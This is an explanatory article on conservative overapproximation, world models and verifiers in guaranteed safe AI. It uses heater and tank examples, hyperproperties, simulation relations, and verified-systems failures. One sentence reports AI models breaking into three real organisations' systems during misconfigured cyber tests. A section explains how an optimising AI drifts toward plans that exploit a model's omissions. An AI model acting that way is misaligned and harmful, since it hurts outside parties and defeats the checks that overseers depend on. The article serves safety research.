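# Conservative Overapproximation in World Models for AI Safety

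## World models, safety specifications and guarantees

Conservative overapproximation means building a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. A proof that nothing bad can happen in the model therefore also holds for the real system. But the model may include bad behaviours that the real system could never produce, and then the proof fails even if the system is safe.

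In AI safety, conservative overapproximation belongs to guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named in their 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each approach combines an AI system with a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs can affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

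The usual alternative to proof is testing. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testers can miss failures. They cite ChatGPT, whose precautions users got around within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. Tests can produce estimated failure rates, but these depend on assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without anyone intervening, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That estimate no longer holds if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. A proof in a world model also depends on assumptions, but they are written into the model, where a regulator can read and dispute them.

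### A heater and a tank

Suppose an AI controller runs the heater on a tank of water, and the water must stay below 50 °C. Once a minute the controller takes a thermometer reading. It turns the heater on if the reading is below 45 °C and off otherwise.

The safety specification is "the water is below 50 °C at every minute". The world model consists of a starting temperature of 40 °C and three statements about the tank:

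- The thermometer is wrong by at most 2 degrees.
- With the heater on, the water warms by between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees a minute.
- With the heater off, the water does not warm.

The verifier proves that the water never reaches 48.5, however long the controller runs. The water starts at 40. The heater runs only when the reading is below 45, so the water itself is below 47, and a minute later it is below 48.5. When the heater is off, the temperature does not rise.

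This model leaves out nearly everything about the tank, including the volume of water, the room temperature and the wattage. Nobody could use it to predict the temperature at noon, which might be 43.1 or 46.8. The claim "the temperature stays below 50" is still accurate, though not exact, and a safety proof needs accuracy first.

Exactness still matters because less can be proved from a vague model. If the limit were 48 °C, the proof would fail because the model allows 48.4 °C. If the real water never passes 46 °C, that violation is a *false alarm*, meaning it is possible in the model but not in the real system. A cautious engineer might instead write that the thermometer may be wrong by 10 degrees. This is also true, but it would raise the highest temperature the model allows to 56.5 °C, so the original proof would fail too.

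Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between the controller's inputs and outputs, such as "the heater is never on when the reading is 45 or more". This property can hold even if the thermometer has fallen out of the tank, so it doesn't guarantee that the tank stays at a safe temperature. Checking relations between inputs and outcomes requires a model of how the outcomes come about. How detailed that model must be depends on the task. For an AI system that translates computer code, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model made of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. For a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the model has to relate molecular structure to disease, which is far harder to specify.

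Machine-learning researchers use "world model" differently, to mean a model, usually trained, that predicts the consequences of actions so that an agent can plan. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys the safety of such models and warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish it, because errors at any stage from observation to feedback can grow into unsafe decisions. A model of the tank could be accurate to a tenth of a degree on average and still be wrong on the one hot afternoon that matters for safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for combining the two senses by building agents that learn models suited to both formal analysis and prediction. Some parts of this approach exist, but as a whole it is still a research programme.

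### The formal definition

An appendix to the 2024 paper gives the definition in symbols. Let A be a set of actions, S a set of world states and O a set of observations. Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X.

- A policy is a function π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). It takes the history of observations and actions, up to the latest observation, and returns a probability for each possible next action. The tank controller ignores everything but the latest reading and gives "on" or "off" probability 1.
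- A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). For a state and an action it returns a set of probability distributions over what the policy observes and what state the world is in next.
- A safety specification is a function ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. It scores a policy in a model.
- A verifier for ψ is an algorithm V : Π × M → P([0, 1]) that computes or estimates this score. Its output is a set of numbers, so it can be a range such as "between 0.9995 and 1".

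A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ in which the verifier's output for π and m is permissible. For example, suppose ψ gives the probability of staying safe, and the *tolerance*, the highest probability of harm the specification accepts, is one in a thousand. Any output range that lies between 0.999 and 1 is then permissible.

The policy works from observations while the world model works from states, so the model includes any difference between the thermometer reading and the water's actual temperature, and the verifier has to account for it. Because m returns a set of distributions but ψ returns a single number, whoever writes the specification must decide how to reduce the set to one score. For safety, the natural choice is the worst case, which is the lowest probability of staying below 50 °C under any distribution the model allows.

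Dalrymple and colleagues cap the score at 1 so that a system can satisfy a specification completely and then be under no pressure to optimise further. With an uncapped reward function, the system could always gain more.

Verifiers vary a great deal in what they deliver. The same paper ranks them from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof concise enough for people to read and check, and counts levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound bound, which means that the true probability of failure is no higher than the verifier's figure, relative to the world model. Finding a formal proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people need to understand only the checker. The definition also admits verifiers that never finish and instead give better and better estimates. (The paper's condition for these looks like a misprint.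 It has the set of candidate scores growing with time, when for an improving estimate the set should shrink.)

No element of the tuple refers to the real world, so a verifier could give a controller a perfect score using a model of the wrong tank. The paper's main definition ties the model to reality through a separate requirement that the model include every potential future effect relevant to the specification.

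### Probability and nondeterminism

The world model returns a set of probability distributions rather than a single one because some uncertainty has no assigned probabilities. This kind of uncertainty is called *nondeterminism*. A nondeterministic model lists several possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and a proof has to hold for each.

Lee and Seshia's textbook *Introduction to Embedded Systems* explains the idea with a traffic light at a pedestrian crossing. To test the light's controller, an engineer needs some model of the pedestrians. A model of how people walk about the city would be far more complicated and detailed than the job requires. Lee and Seshia instead use a small state machine which, when nobody is waiting, may either stay as it is or produce a pedestrian. The machine doesn't specify how likely either move is, and it allows for a world in which nobody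 ever turns up. They call this kind of model nondeterministic, and "quite distinct" from a stochastic model, which includes likelihoods.

Suppose the water in the tank starts at 40 °C and the heater runs for ten minutes. If the model gives only a range of 0.5 to 1.5 degrees a minute, the water may reach 55 °C, and a proof has to cover that case. If the model also assumes that every rise within the range is equally likely and that each minute is independent of the others, the water ends up near 50 °C and passes 53 °C only about 3 times in 10,000. This answer is much sharper, but it is wrong if the minutes are not independent, and they may well not be. A half-empty tank, for example, warms quickly in every minute, and the plain range is still right in that case.

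Many models need both nondeterminism and probability. *A Companion of "Relating Strong Behavioral Equivalences for Processes"* (2013) describes a standard way to combine them, in which the choice among available transitions is nondeterministic and each transition leads to a random next state. Such a model is purely nondeterministic if every transition has only one possible next state, and purely probabilistic if every state has at most one transition. The function m above has the same structure, and the sets it returns include credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions used when the right one is unknown.

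To compute with a mixture of nondeterminism and probability, researchers first fix all the nondeterministic choices. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) credits this approach to Pnueli and notes that Halpern and Tuttle call each way of fixing the choices an "adversary". Once the adversary is fixed, only ordinary probability remains. A cautious verifier can then use the adversary that makes harm most likely. Choosing the worst case is a common convention. According to *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025), earlier work mostly treats nondeterminism as "demonic", meaning that a hostile outsider makes the choices, whereas in "angelic" nondeterminism the programmer makes them. Safety proofs need the demonic reading for anything the AI system does not control.

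*Refinement for Probabilistic Systems with Nondeterminism* (2011) takes a Bayesian view, treating nondeterminism as incomplete knowledge of the probabilities rather than something separate from probability. It represents the unknown probabilities as parameters in its formulas. A safety proof that holds for every value of the parameters is still a worst-case proof. The guarantee weakens only when someone assigns probabilities to the parameter values and averages over them, because it then depends on those probabilities being right.

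### Soundness, completeness and coverage

The words "sound" and "complete" cause a lot of confusion here. In logic, a system is sound if everything it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Builders of program analysers, which are tools that look for errors in code, word the definitions differently. Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, calls an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. When a reader told him he had it backwards, Meyer replied that the definitions agree, since an analyser in effect proves a program correct by passing it. If every program it passes is free of errors, it must have caught all the faulty ones.

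Even then, whether an error makes an analysis unsound or incomplete depends on what the tool is for. In Meyer's example, an analyser wrongly reports that a piece of code can never run. If the tool is a style checker, the programmer gets a needless warning and the analysis is incomplete. If the tool is a compiler that deletes unreachable code, it deletes code that the program needs, and the analysis is unsound. Usage also varies by type of tool. According to a 2016 talk abstract from the programming conference SPLASH, "sound" typically means warning only of true bugs when applied to tools that examine a program while it runs, which is what Meyer calls complete.

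Let Real be the set of behaviours of the real system, Model the set the world model allows, and Bad the set that violates the specification. The verifier shows that Model and Bad do not overlap. If Model contains Real, this result also holds for the real system. A model that contains Real is a *sound overapproximation*, and safety proofs in it are sound in the logician's sense but usually not complete. If Model includes a bad behaviour that Real lacks, the real system may be safe, but no proof in that model can show it.

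In discussions of world models, however, people often call a model "complete" when it leaves out nothing that matters, which formal verification calls soundness. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word in yet another sense when they write that a world model need not be "complete", meaning that it need not describe the whole world. A less ambiguous term is *coverage*, which means that the model allows every real effect relevant to the specification. A model of the tank can omit its colour and still have coverage, but the model above lacks coverage if sunlight can warm the water with the heater off.

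A model's *precision* is how little it allows beyond what can really happen. Meyer measures an analyser's precision as the share of its reported violations that are real, so a tool that gives 100 warnings, 20 of them real, has a precision of 0.2. A tank's possible temperature histories can't be counted this way because there are infinitely many, but bounds can be compared. A model that bounds the temperature at 48.5 °C is more precise than one that bounds it at 56.5 °C.

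### Why the goals conflict

Engineers have to trade off coverage, precision and computation. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, because a model in which the water can jump to any temperature at any moment misses nothing, but every controller fails in such a model. Adding detail, such as the volume of water, the lid and the weather, restores precision, but each new variable multiplies the number of states. Lee and Seshia give the number of states as n·pᵐ for a machine with n basic states and m variables that can each take p values, so ten variables with a hundred values each give at least 10²⁰ states. The engineer can merge states or drop variables to reduce the computation, but this loses precision even when done cautiously, and careless simplification loses coverage.

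Conservative overapproximation was developed long before AI safety research took it up. It comes from program analysis and from control engineering, where engineers prove that a controller keeps a physical system within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the work on control as a forerunner of their own. They don't claim that their three-part design is new, and they trace it to Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver of 1961. The ideas reached AI safety in the 2020s through several separate agendas, from Szegedy's in 2020 to Bengio's in 2024. Four coauthors of the Dalrymple paper say the Bletchley summit on AI safety made them aware of how similar their agendas were.

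Program analysts have mostly given up some coverage to keep their tools practical. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto in Communications of the ACM, reported no known realistic tool for analysing whole programs that did not deliberately ignore some possible behaviours. One cause is "eval", a JavaScript command that runs a piece of text as code. Since the text could be anything, a sound analyser has to assume that the command can do anything. This makes the results too vague to use, and often slower to compute because the analyser has to track a huge set of imaginary behaviours. Practical tools may therefore treat "eval" as doing nothing unless they can work out the text. The manifesto defends this for bug finders and code editors, whose users can tolerate a missed behaviour, but it distinguishes these tools from program verifiers, and a safety proof for an AI system is a form of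 verification.

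## Why a safety proof must cover every relevant effect

The 2024 paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three criteria, the third of which concerns the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model include all "potential future effects" of the AI system and its environment that bear on the safety specification, and that it conservatively overapproximate them if feasible. Most of these qualifiers change what an engineer has to do.

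An effect is *potential* if it could happen, even if it never has. A tank model fitted to a year of readings may not account for a heatwave the next year. Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers should assume conditions will change, because using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. *Future* effects include slow ones, such as limescale building up on the thermometer, if they happen within the time the guarantee covers, called the horizon. Effects of the *environment* count as well as those of the AI system, because the specification limits the water's temperature whatever heats it.

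"Modelled" is a weaker requirement than "overapproximated". If sunlight can warm the tank, a model in which it adds exactly 0.05 degrees a minute includes the effect but doesn't cover a day when it adds 0.1. A model that allows any value from 0 to 0.2 overapproximates the effect. The words "if feasible" allow for effects that nobody knows how to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that one system may combine rigorous models of its own machinery with weaker models of its interactions with people. A guarantee that relies on an estimate can fail if the estimate is wrong.

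A sceptic could object that the world is too complex for any model to meet this criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. This argument holds better for a plan's goal than for its side effects. A plan can reach its goal reliably and still release a gas that neither the AI nor anyone else has modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every other safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world too. This reply is better, but it defends world models in general and doesn't show that anyone can satisfy the third criterion.

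### The inclusion argument

The criterion matters because a proof that nothing harmful happens in the model also holds for the real system if the model allows everything that can really happen.

*A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines the terms needed to make this exact. A trace is a sequence of states, such as the temperature of the tank at each minute. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. Let P be the set of traces in which the water stays below 50 °C, Model the set of the model's traces, and Real the set of the real system's traces. The verifier shows that Model ⊆ P, and coverage means that Real ⊆ Model. Together they give Real ⊆ P.

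A verifier can prove Model ⊆ P by calculation because both sets are defined mathematically. Real is not, so engineers have to support Real ⊆ Model with measurements and physical knowledge, usually by comparing the model with the world one step at a time.

Suppose sunlight warms the water by 0.1 degrees a minute while the heater is off. Water at 48 °C then reaches 50 °C after 20 minutes. The model doesn't include this trace, because in the model water never warms with the heater off. The controller correctly keeps the heater off, and the proof contains no mistake. If the engineer adds sunlight to the model, the proof fails, because the sun can now warm the tank indefinitely. To recover the proof, the engineer would have to add another true statement, for example that above 47 °C the tank always loses more heat to the room than the sun supplies.

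A similar argument works for probabilities. If the world model's set of probability distributions contains the true one at every step, whatever happened before, then the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability the model allows. If the true distribution is missing at even one step, this bound is no longer guaranteed.

### What inclusion does not prove

Inclusion lets an engineer carry over claims about what never happens from the model to the real system, but not claims about what *can* happen. Suppose the specification also requires that an operator can always stop the heater with an emergency switch. A cautious model allows for a faulty switch, so pressing it stops the heater in some of the model's traces but not in others. In the model, then, the operator can stop the heater. If the real switch is broken, the operator can't stop the real heater, even though every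 real trace still belongs to the model. To prove that something can happen, an engineer needs an underapproximation, a model that allows only what the real system can do.

A claim that something good happens in every trace does carry over from the model to the real system, because it is a trace property. But it is hard to prove in a conservative model, because once the model allows the heater to fail, it includes traces in which the water never warms. A controller that never turns the heater on satisfies the original specification, so the engineer needs a separate specification to rule out useless controllers.

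Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, explains that secrecy and other requirements on the flow of information can't be judged from single executions of a system, because they concern the relationship between several. Noninterference, for example, requires that an observer without access to secrets sees exactly what they would have seen if a privileged user had done nothing. Such requirements are called *hyperproperties* and are defined as sets of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the system's whole set of traces is a member of it. A subset of a member need not be a member itself, so the inclusion argument fails.

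For example, suppose an AI assistant at a clinic knows whether a patient is infected and shows a red or green light in the waiting room. The world model allows either colour in either case, so there are four possible traces: infected and red, infected and green, healthy and red, healthy and green. In this model, nobody can work out the diagnosis from the light. The real assistant shows red for infected patients and green for healthy ones. The model includes both of these traces, so it has coverage, but anyone who sees the real assistant's light can work out the diagnosis.

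The model satisfies generalized noninterference. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) defines this as the requirement that for every pair of traces π and π′, there is a trace π″ that agrees with π on the public events and with π′ on the secret ones. For example, if π is "infected and red" and π′ is "healthy and green", then π″ must be "healthy and red". The model contains this trace, but the real assistant never produces it.

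Programmers call this the "refinement paradox". Refinement replaces a loose description with a more definite one that allows fewer behaviours. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) notes that refinement generally preserves safety properties but not security ones. It illustrates the paradox with an operation that may return either true or false.

Some stricter secrecy requirements still hold when traces are removed from the model. For example, if every trace shows the same colour, the remaining traces will too. But a cautious model usually fails such a requirement, because it lets the colour vary for reasons unrelated to the secret. The engineer must therefore choose between a strict requirement that produces false alarms in nondeterministic models and a lenient one that may not hold in reality.

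Researchers have looked for conditions under which refinement keeps secrets from leaking. In *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, Kammüller (2024) derives some from the "shadow", a concept inspired by Morgan's work. Concurrent programs make this harder. According to *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), methods for sequential programs can miss a leak between concurrent ones because they skip the intermediate steps in which it occurs.

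The distinction matters for guaranteed safe AI because Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly than formal verification researchers do. Their possible specifications include hyperproperties, for which an overapproximating model may not be enough.

### Optimisation against model errors

An omission becomes more dangerous when an AI system searches for the best plan. Suppose the world model leaves out an effect, and as a result 1 in 1,000 of the plans that pass verification is harmful. Picking one of these plans at random carries a 0.001 risk of harm. If the errors are independent, an AI that examines 1,000 such plans encounters at least one harmful plan with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. With 10,000 plans, the probability is above 0.9999.

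If harmful plans score no better than the others, the AI's choice is harmful only 1 time in 1,000, however many plans it examines. But leaving an effect out of the model often makes harmful plans score higher. For example, if a model of a factory includes the price of filters but not the fumes they remove, plans without filters look cheaper and just as safe. If the harmful plans always score highest, the AI chooses one whenever it finds one, and the risk rises from 0.001 to 0.63.

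If the model is too cautious and rejects a good plan, the AI chooses another and loses some performance, but the safety guarantee still holds. If the model covers every relevant effect and the verifier is sound, no unsafe plan will pass, so the AI can search a million plans without weakening the guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for including model error in a guarantee. Suppose a specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model, it should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.37. The arithmetic is the same as in the search example, except that the thousand chances of error are steps in one plan rather than alternative plans. The formula is cautious because it counts every model error as a violation.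 Under this formula, a guarantee of 0.999 over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million.

The formula also depends on how the errors are distributed. It holds if the chance of an error at each step, given that no error has happened yet, is at most ε. Knowing only that each step has an overall error rate of 1 run in 1,000 is not enough, because the errors could be spread out so that every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one, making the guaranteed probability of safety 0.

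Most importantly, ε has to apply to the steps that this policy takes. Suppose an engineer tests the tank model at random temperatures and finds it wrong in 1 test out of 1,000, always just below 47 °C. A controller that holds the water just below 47 °C runs into the error every minute. An AI that has optimised its policy against the model may well end up in such a region, because the region looks attractive if the model is too optimistic there. An estimate of ε from other policies can therefore be far too low. The engineer needs an ε that holds for every policy the AI could choose, or a way to detect model errors while the system is running.

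### Deciding what is relevant

An engineer who has a detailed model can find the relevant variables mechanically. The engineer starts with the variables in the specification, adds every variable that can directly influence one of them, and repeats this for the added variables until no new ones appear. In model checking, the resulting set is called the cone of influence. Variables outside it can't affect whether the specification holds, so the engineer can drop them.

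The tank's specification mentions only the temperature. The heater, the sunlight and the amount of water affect the temperature directly. The controller's command affects the heater, and the thermometer reading affects the command. The label on the tank affects none of these, so the model can omit it.

The tank's colour made no difference in the original model, but it matters once the model includes sunlight, because a black tank absorbs more heat than a white one. The engineer can still leave colour out if the model's range for heating by sunlight is wide enough to cover a black tank.

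This procedure follows only the influences that someone has written down. If the detailed model has no link between sunlight and temperature, the procedure never reaches sunlight. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the *frame problem*. To reason logically about an action, one must also state what the action leaves unchanged. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number. With n actions and m facts that could change, they might need m × n such statements.

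Assuming that nothing changes unless the model includes a reason for it to change is a common shortcut, but it is risky in a safety proof. For example, the statement "With the heater off, the water does not warm" is false if sunlight warms the water. A conservative model instead allows anything to change unless a statement rules it out. But the engineer can't simply delete the statement about the heater, because no controller can be proven safe if the model allows the water to jump to any temperature. Each statement of this kind makes the model more precise but could also rule out something that can really happen.

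Later researchers described two related problems. The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. Heating the tank makes water evaporate, and a smaller amount of water heats faster, so the limit of 1.5 degrees a minute might hold on Monday but fail by Friday. The *qualification problem* concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. The command "off" stops the heater only if the relay hasn't stuck, the wiring is intact, and other conditions hold, and nobody can list them all. If the engineer covers them all by letting the command fail at any time in the model, the modeled heater might never turn off, and the proof fails.

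None of these methods covers effects that nobody has thought of. An engineer can partly allow for them by adding a margin, such as "all other influences together change the temperature by at most 0.05 degrees a minute". This works as long as the unknown effects are small. But the margin is based on experience with the tank, and it would be too small if someone poured in a bucket of boiling water. Experience is an even weaker guide when an AI system can invent actions that nobody has tried before.

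### Proofs undone by omitted effects

Software proofs have already failed in this way. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate data across several servers, each with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The researchers found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and eleven involved the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. They found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of searching, whereas mature systems without proofs had many.

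All eleven shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions in the verified code about its surroundings. One system, Chapar, assumed a reliable network but sent updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, client A stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". Client B read the request and stored "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered A's first packet again, and the server applied it again, so client C could see the reply but found "NA" where the request should have been. Chapar's proof was supposed to rule out this kind of inconsistency.

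Another system, Verdi, assumed that a crash could not interrupt a disk write halfway through. When a crash did, the server read an incomplete log entry and crashed every time it tried to recover. Verdi also ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and tried to catch up. The code that failed was generated from the verified program, but the proof did not cover memory use.

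Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. The developers of Verdi and Chapar had not tried to prove that their servers would keep running, and a stopped server returns no wrong answers. Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. The proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered. The bugs were concentrated at the edges of the verified code, typically in a few hundred lines, which makes it practical to test the assumptions directly. The researchers built a toolkit that does this, partly by deliberately duplicating packets and interrupting disk writes, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

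Safety tests of AI systems can also depend on false assumptions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated test environments to the internet, and that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

An omission in the proofs for WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi connections, affected far more people. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers published a security proof for this "four-way handshake" in 2005, and *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) says the proof seems to be correct. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as it never uses the same nonce (a number used once) twice with the same key. In WPA2, the nonce increases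 by one with each packet.

Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) described how to break the protocol anyway. When the device receives message 3, it sends message 4 as confirmation, installs the key, and sets the nonce to its starting value. If message 4 gets lost, the access point sends message 3 again, so an attacker can block message 4 to make the device reinstall the same key and reset the nonce. The device then encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used, which allows the attacker to decrypt them.

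This attack doesn't contradict the handshake proofs or the encryption proofs. The key stays secret, and the attacker can't impersonate the device or the access point during the handshake. But the handshake proofs do not model when a device installs the key, and the encryption proofs assume that nonces never repeat. Nobody had proved that the handshake satisfied this assumption. Windows and iOS resisted this version of the attack only because they violated the Wi-Fi standard by ignoring the repeated message 3.

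Vanhoef and his coauthor Piessens proposed countermeasures to the attacks, and the IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found ways around both. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. Protocol models usually assume perfect encryption, but theirs lets the attacker exploit repeated nonces. It also includes features that had seemed irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode that turned out to be a possible source of vulnerabilities. The model allows the attacks when there are no countermeasures. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with certain later countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. Their proof covers the design of the protocol, so a device whose software departs from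 that design could still be vulnerable.

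## How a simpler model can safely stand in for a complex world

Coverage concerns whole histories, and even a simple system has too many of them to check individually. Consider a storage tank without a heater, whose water level is a whole number from 0 to 8. The tank starts at 0 and overflows at 8. Each minute the level changes by one of three rules:

- At levels 0 to 4, it rises by 1 or 2.
- At levels 5 and 6, a drain opens and the level falls by 3.
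- At level 7, the drain fails and the level rises to 8.

The tank has 192 possible histories over ten minutes and 19,495 over twenty. But the rules allow only 13 different steps, such as 4 to 5 or 6 to 3. If an engineer can prove coverage by checking steps, the work doesn't grow with the length of the history.

### Matching single steps

Around 1970, Robin Milner worked out how a simpler model can safely stand in for a more complex system. decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025) recounts that he had noticed programmers often store data in an awkward form to save time or memory, while still thinking in terms of a tidier program they never wrote. He proposed proving the awkward program correct by matching it, state by state, with the tidy one. In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971), he called the match a *simulation*.

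For the tank, suppose the engineer wants a model with three states: low (levels 0 to 4), high (5 to 7) and overflow (8). A simulation relation gives each real state one or more counterparts in the model. Here, the counterpart of a level is its group. The relation has to meet three conditions:

1. Every state in which the real system can start has a counterpart in which the model can start.
2. If t is a counterpart of s, and the real system can move from s to s′, then the model can move from t to some counterpart of s′.
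3. If s violates the safety specification, so does every counterpart of s.

Coverage follows by induction. For any real history s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the first condition ensures that the model can start in a counterpart t₀ of s₀. If the model has matched the history as far as sₖ and is in a counterpart tₖ, then by the second condition it can move to a counterpart tₖ₊₁ when the real system moves to sₖ₊₁. The model can therefore match every step up to sₙ. If the tank overflows at some point in the real history, the model overflows at the same point by the third condition. So if no history of the model includes an overflow, no real history does either.

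Writers disagree about which system "simulates" the other. In Milner's first memo, the real program simulates the ideal one, whereas many later authors say that the abstract model simulates the real system. Under either usage, a safety proof requires the model to match every step of the real system, though the model may also include steps that the real system never takes.

*Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995) proves that simulations can be chained. If a coarse model covers a detailed one, and the detailed one covers the real system, then the coarse model also covers the real system. An engineer can therefore simplify in stages. Only the most detailed model has to be compared with the physical world by measurement, and mathematical proof is enough for the later stages. According to decomposition.al, large verification projects, including the one for the seL4 operating-system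 kernel, use proofs of this kind.

### Grouping the tank's levels

To keep coverage, the three-state model needs a step from one group to another whenever at least one level in the first group can move to at least one level in the second. VCLA (2012), the Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms, calls this *existential abstraction*. It gives the tank model four steps:

| Step in the model | Real steps behind it |
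|---|---|
| low → low | 0→1, 0→2, 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 2→4, 3→4 |
| low → high | 3→5, 4→5, 4→6 |
| high → low | 5→2, 6→3 |
| high → overflow | 7→8 |

The model can start in low, move to high and then overflow, so the proof of safety fails. This is a false alarm, because only level 7 leads to an overflow and the real tank never gets above level 6. The water rises by at most 2 levels at a time, and only when it is at level 4 or below. At level 5 or 6, the tank drains.

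Each step in the false alarm corresponds to a real step, but the second real step can't directly follow the first. The move from low to high ends at level 5 or 6, and the move from high to overflow begins at 7. The model doesn't record which level in the high group the water is at, so it allows a history in which the water arrives at 5 and leaves from 7. The engineer could remove the false alarm by putting level 7 in its own group.

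Leaving out rare steps would be a worse mistake. Only 3 of the 10 steps from low levels lead to the high group. If the engineer ignored those 3 because they are rare, the model would stay in the low group forever, and a verifier could "prove" that the water never rises above 4.

The choice of groups also determines which specifications the model can express. VCLA gives two ways to group the integers: by sign (negative, zero or positive) and by whether they are even or odd. Grouping the tank's levels into even and odd would put the starting level, 0, in the same group as the overflow level, 8. Under the third condition, the whole even group would then count as a violation, so every history would begin with a violation.

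The table lists all 13 real steps, but listing every step is impractical for a system with billions of states. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long describe a way to construct the abstract model from a program without building the detailed one. For the tank, the rule "rises by 1 or 2 from a level of at most 4" is enough to show that water in the low group ends up between 1 and 6, so it must be in the low or high group. Clarke and colleagues' system can analyse examples including a pipelined arithmetic circuit.

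Lynch and Vaandrager note that, in practice, engineers almost always prove some invariants, which are statements true of every reachable state, before they check individual steps. If the engineer had already proved that the level never exceeds 6, the step from 7 to 8 would need no match in the model. For a tank this small, though, proving that invariant would already prove the system safe.

### The footnote on "sound abstraction"

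Dalrymple and colleagues state the step condition in a footnote, as the definition of a "sound abstraction". The real system has a state space X and dynamics f : X → ΔX, which give what can come next from each state. The abstract model has a state space A and dynamics g : A → ΔA. An abstraction relation a : X → P(A) gives the set of abstract counterparts of each real state. The requirement is

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

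The formula makes sense only if ∘ is read from left to right, the reverse of the usual mathematical convention. Under the usual convention, f ∘ a would mean "apply a, then f", which is impossible here because a produces abstract states and f accepts only real ones. Read from left to right, the left side means "take a real step, then translate the result", and the right side means "translate, then take an abstract step". Every result of the left side must also be a result of the right side.

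The footnote doesn't define ⪯. Without probabilities, f and g can return sets of possible next states, and ⪯ can mean "is a subset of". From level 4, the real tank moves to 5 or 6, and both translate to high. Level 4 itself translates to low, from which the model can move to low or high. {high} is a subset of {low, high}, so the condition holds at level 4. At level 7, the corresponding sets are {overflow} and {low, overflow}.

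The footnote also gives the concept two other names, "reverse simulation" and "oplax coalgebra morphism". Urabe and Hasuo (2018) explain the second in *Quantitative Simulations by Matrices*. It corresponds to what computer scientists call a *backward simulation*. They write its step condition as M·X ⊑ X·N, where the matrix M contains the real steps, the matrix X the translation and the matrix N the model's steps. This is the footnote's formula, because their matrix products run from left to right.

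The second condition in the list above describes a *forward* simulation, in which every counterpart of the earlier state must have a step to some counterpart of the later one. In a *backward* simulation, every counterpart of the later state must have a step from some counterpart of the earlier one. The two agree if each real state has exactly one counterpart, as in the tank example, but can differ if groups overlap.

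Lynch and Vaandrager's definition of a backward simulation includes two requirements that the footnote omits. Every counterpart of a real starting state must be a starting state of the model, and every real state must have at least one counterpart. Without the second requirement, an engineer could choose an a that maps every level to the empty set. The left side of the formula would then be empty, so the condition would hold for any model, including one in which the tank stays at 0 forever.

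Histories that never end need a further condition. For example, a real pump might run forever, while the pump in the model stops after an arbitrary finite number of strokes, fixed at the start. The model matches every finite history of the real pump, and there is a backward simulation between them. Yet the model would let us prove that the pump eventually stops, which is false of the real pump. Lynch and Vaandrager rule this out by requiring each real state to have only finitely many counterparts in the model. A proof that the tank never overflows doesn't need this condition, because any overflow happens after a finite number of steps.

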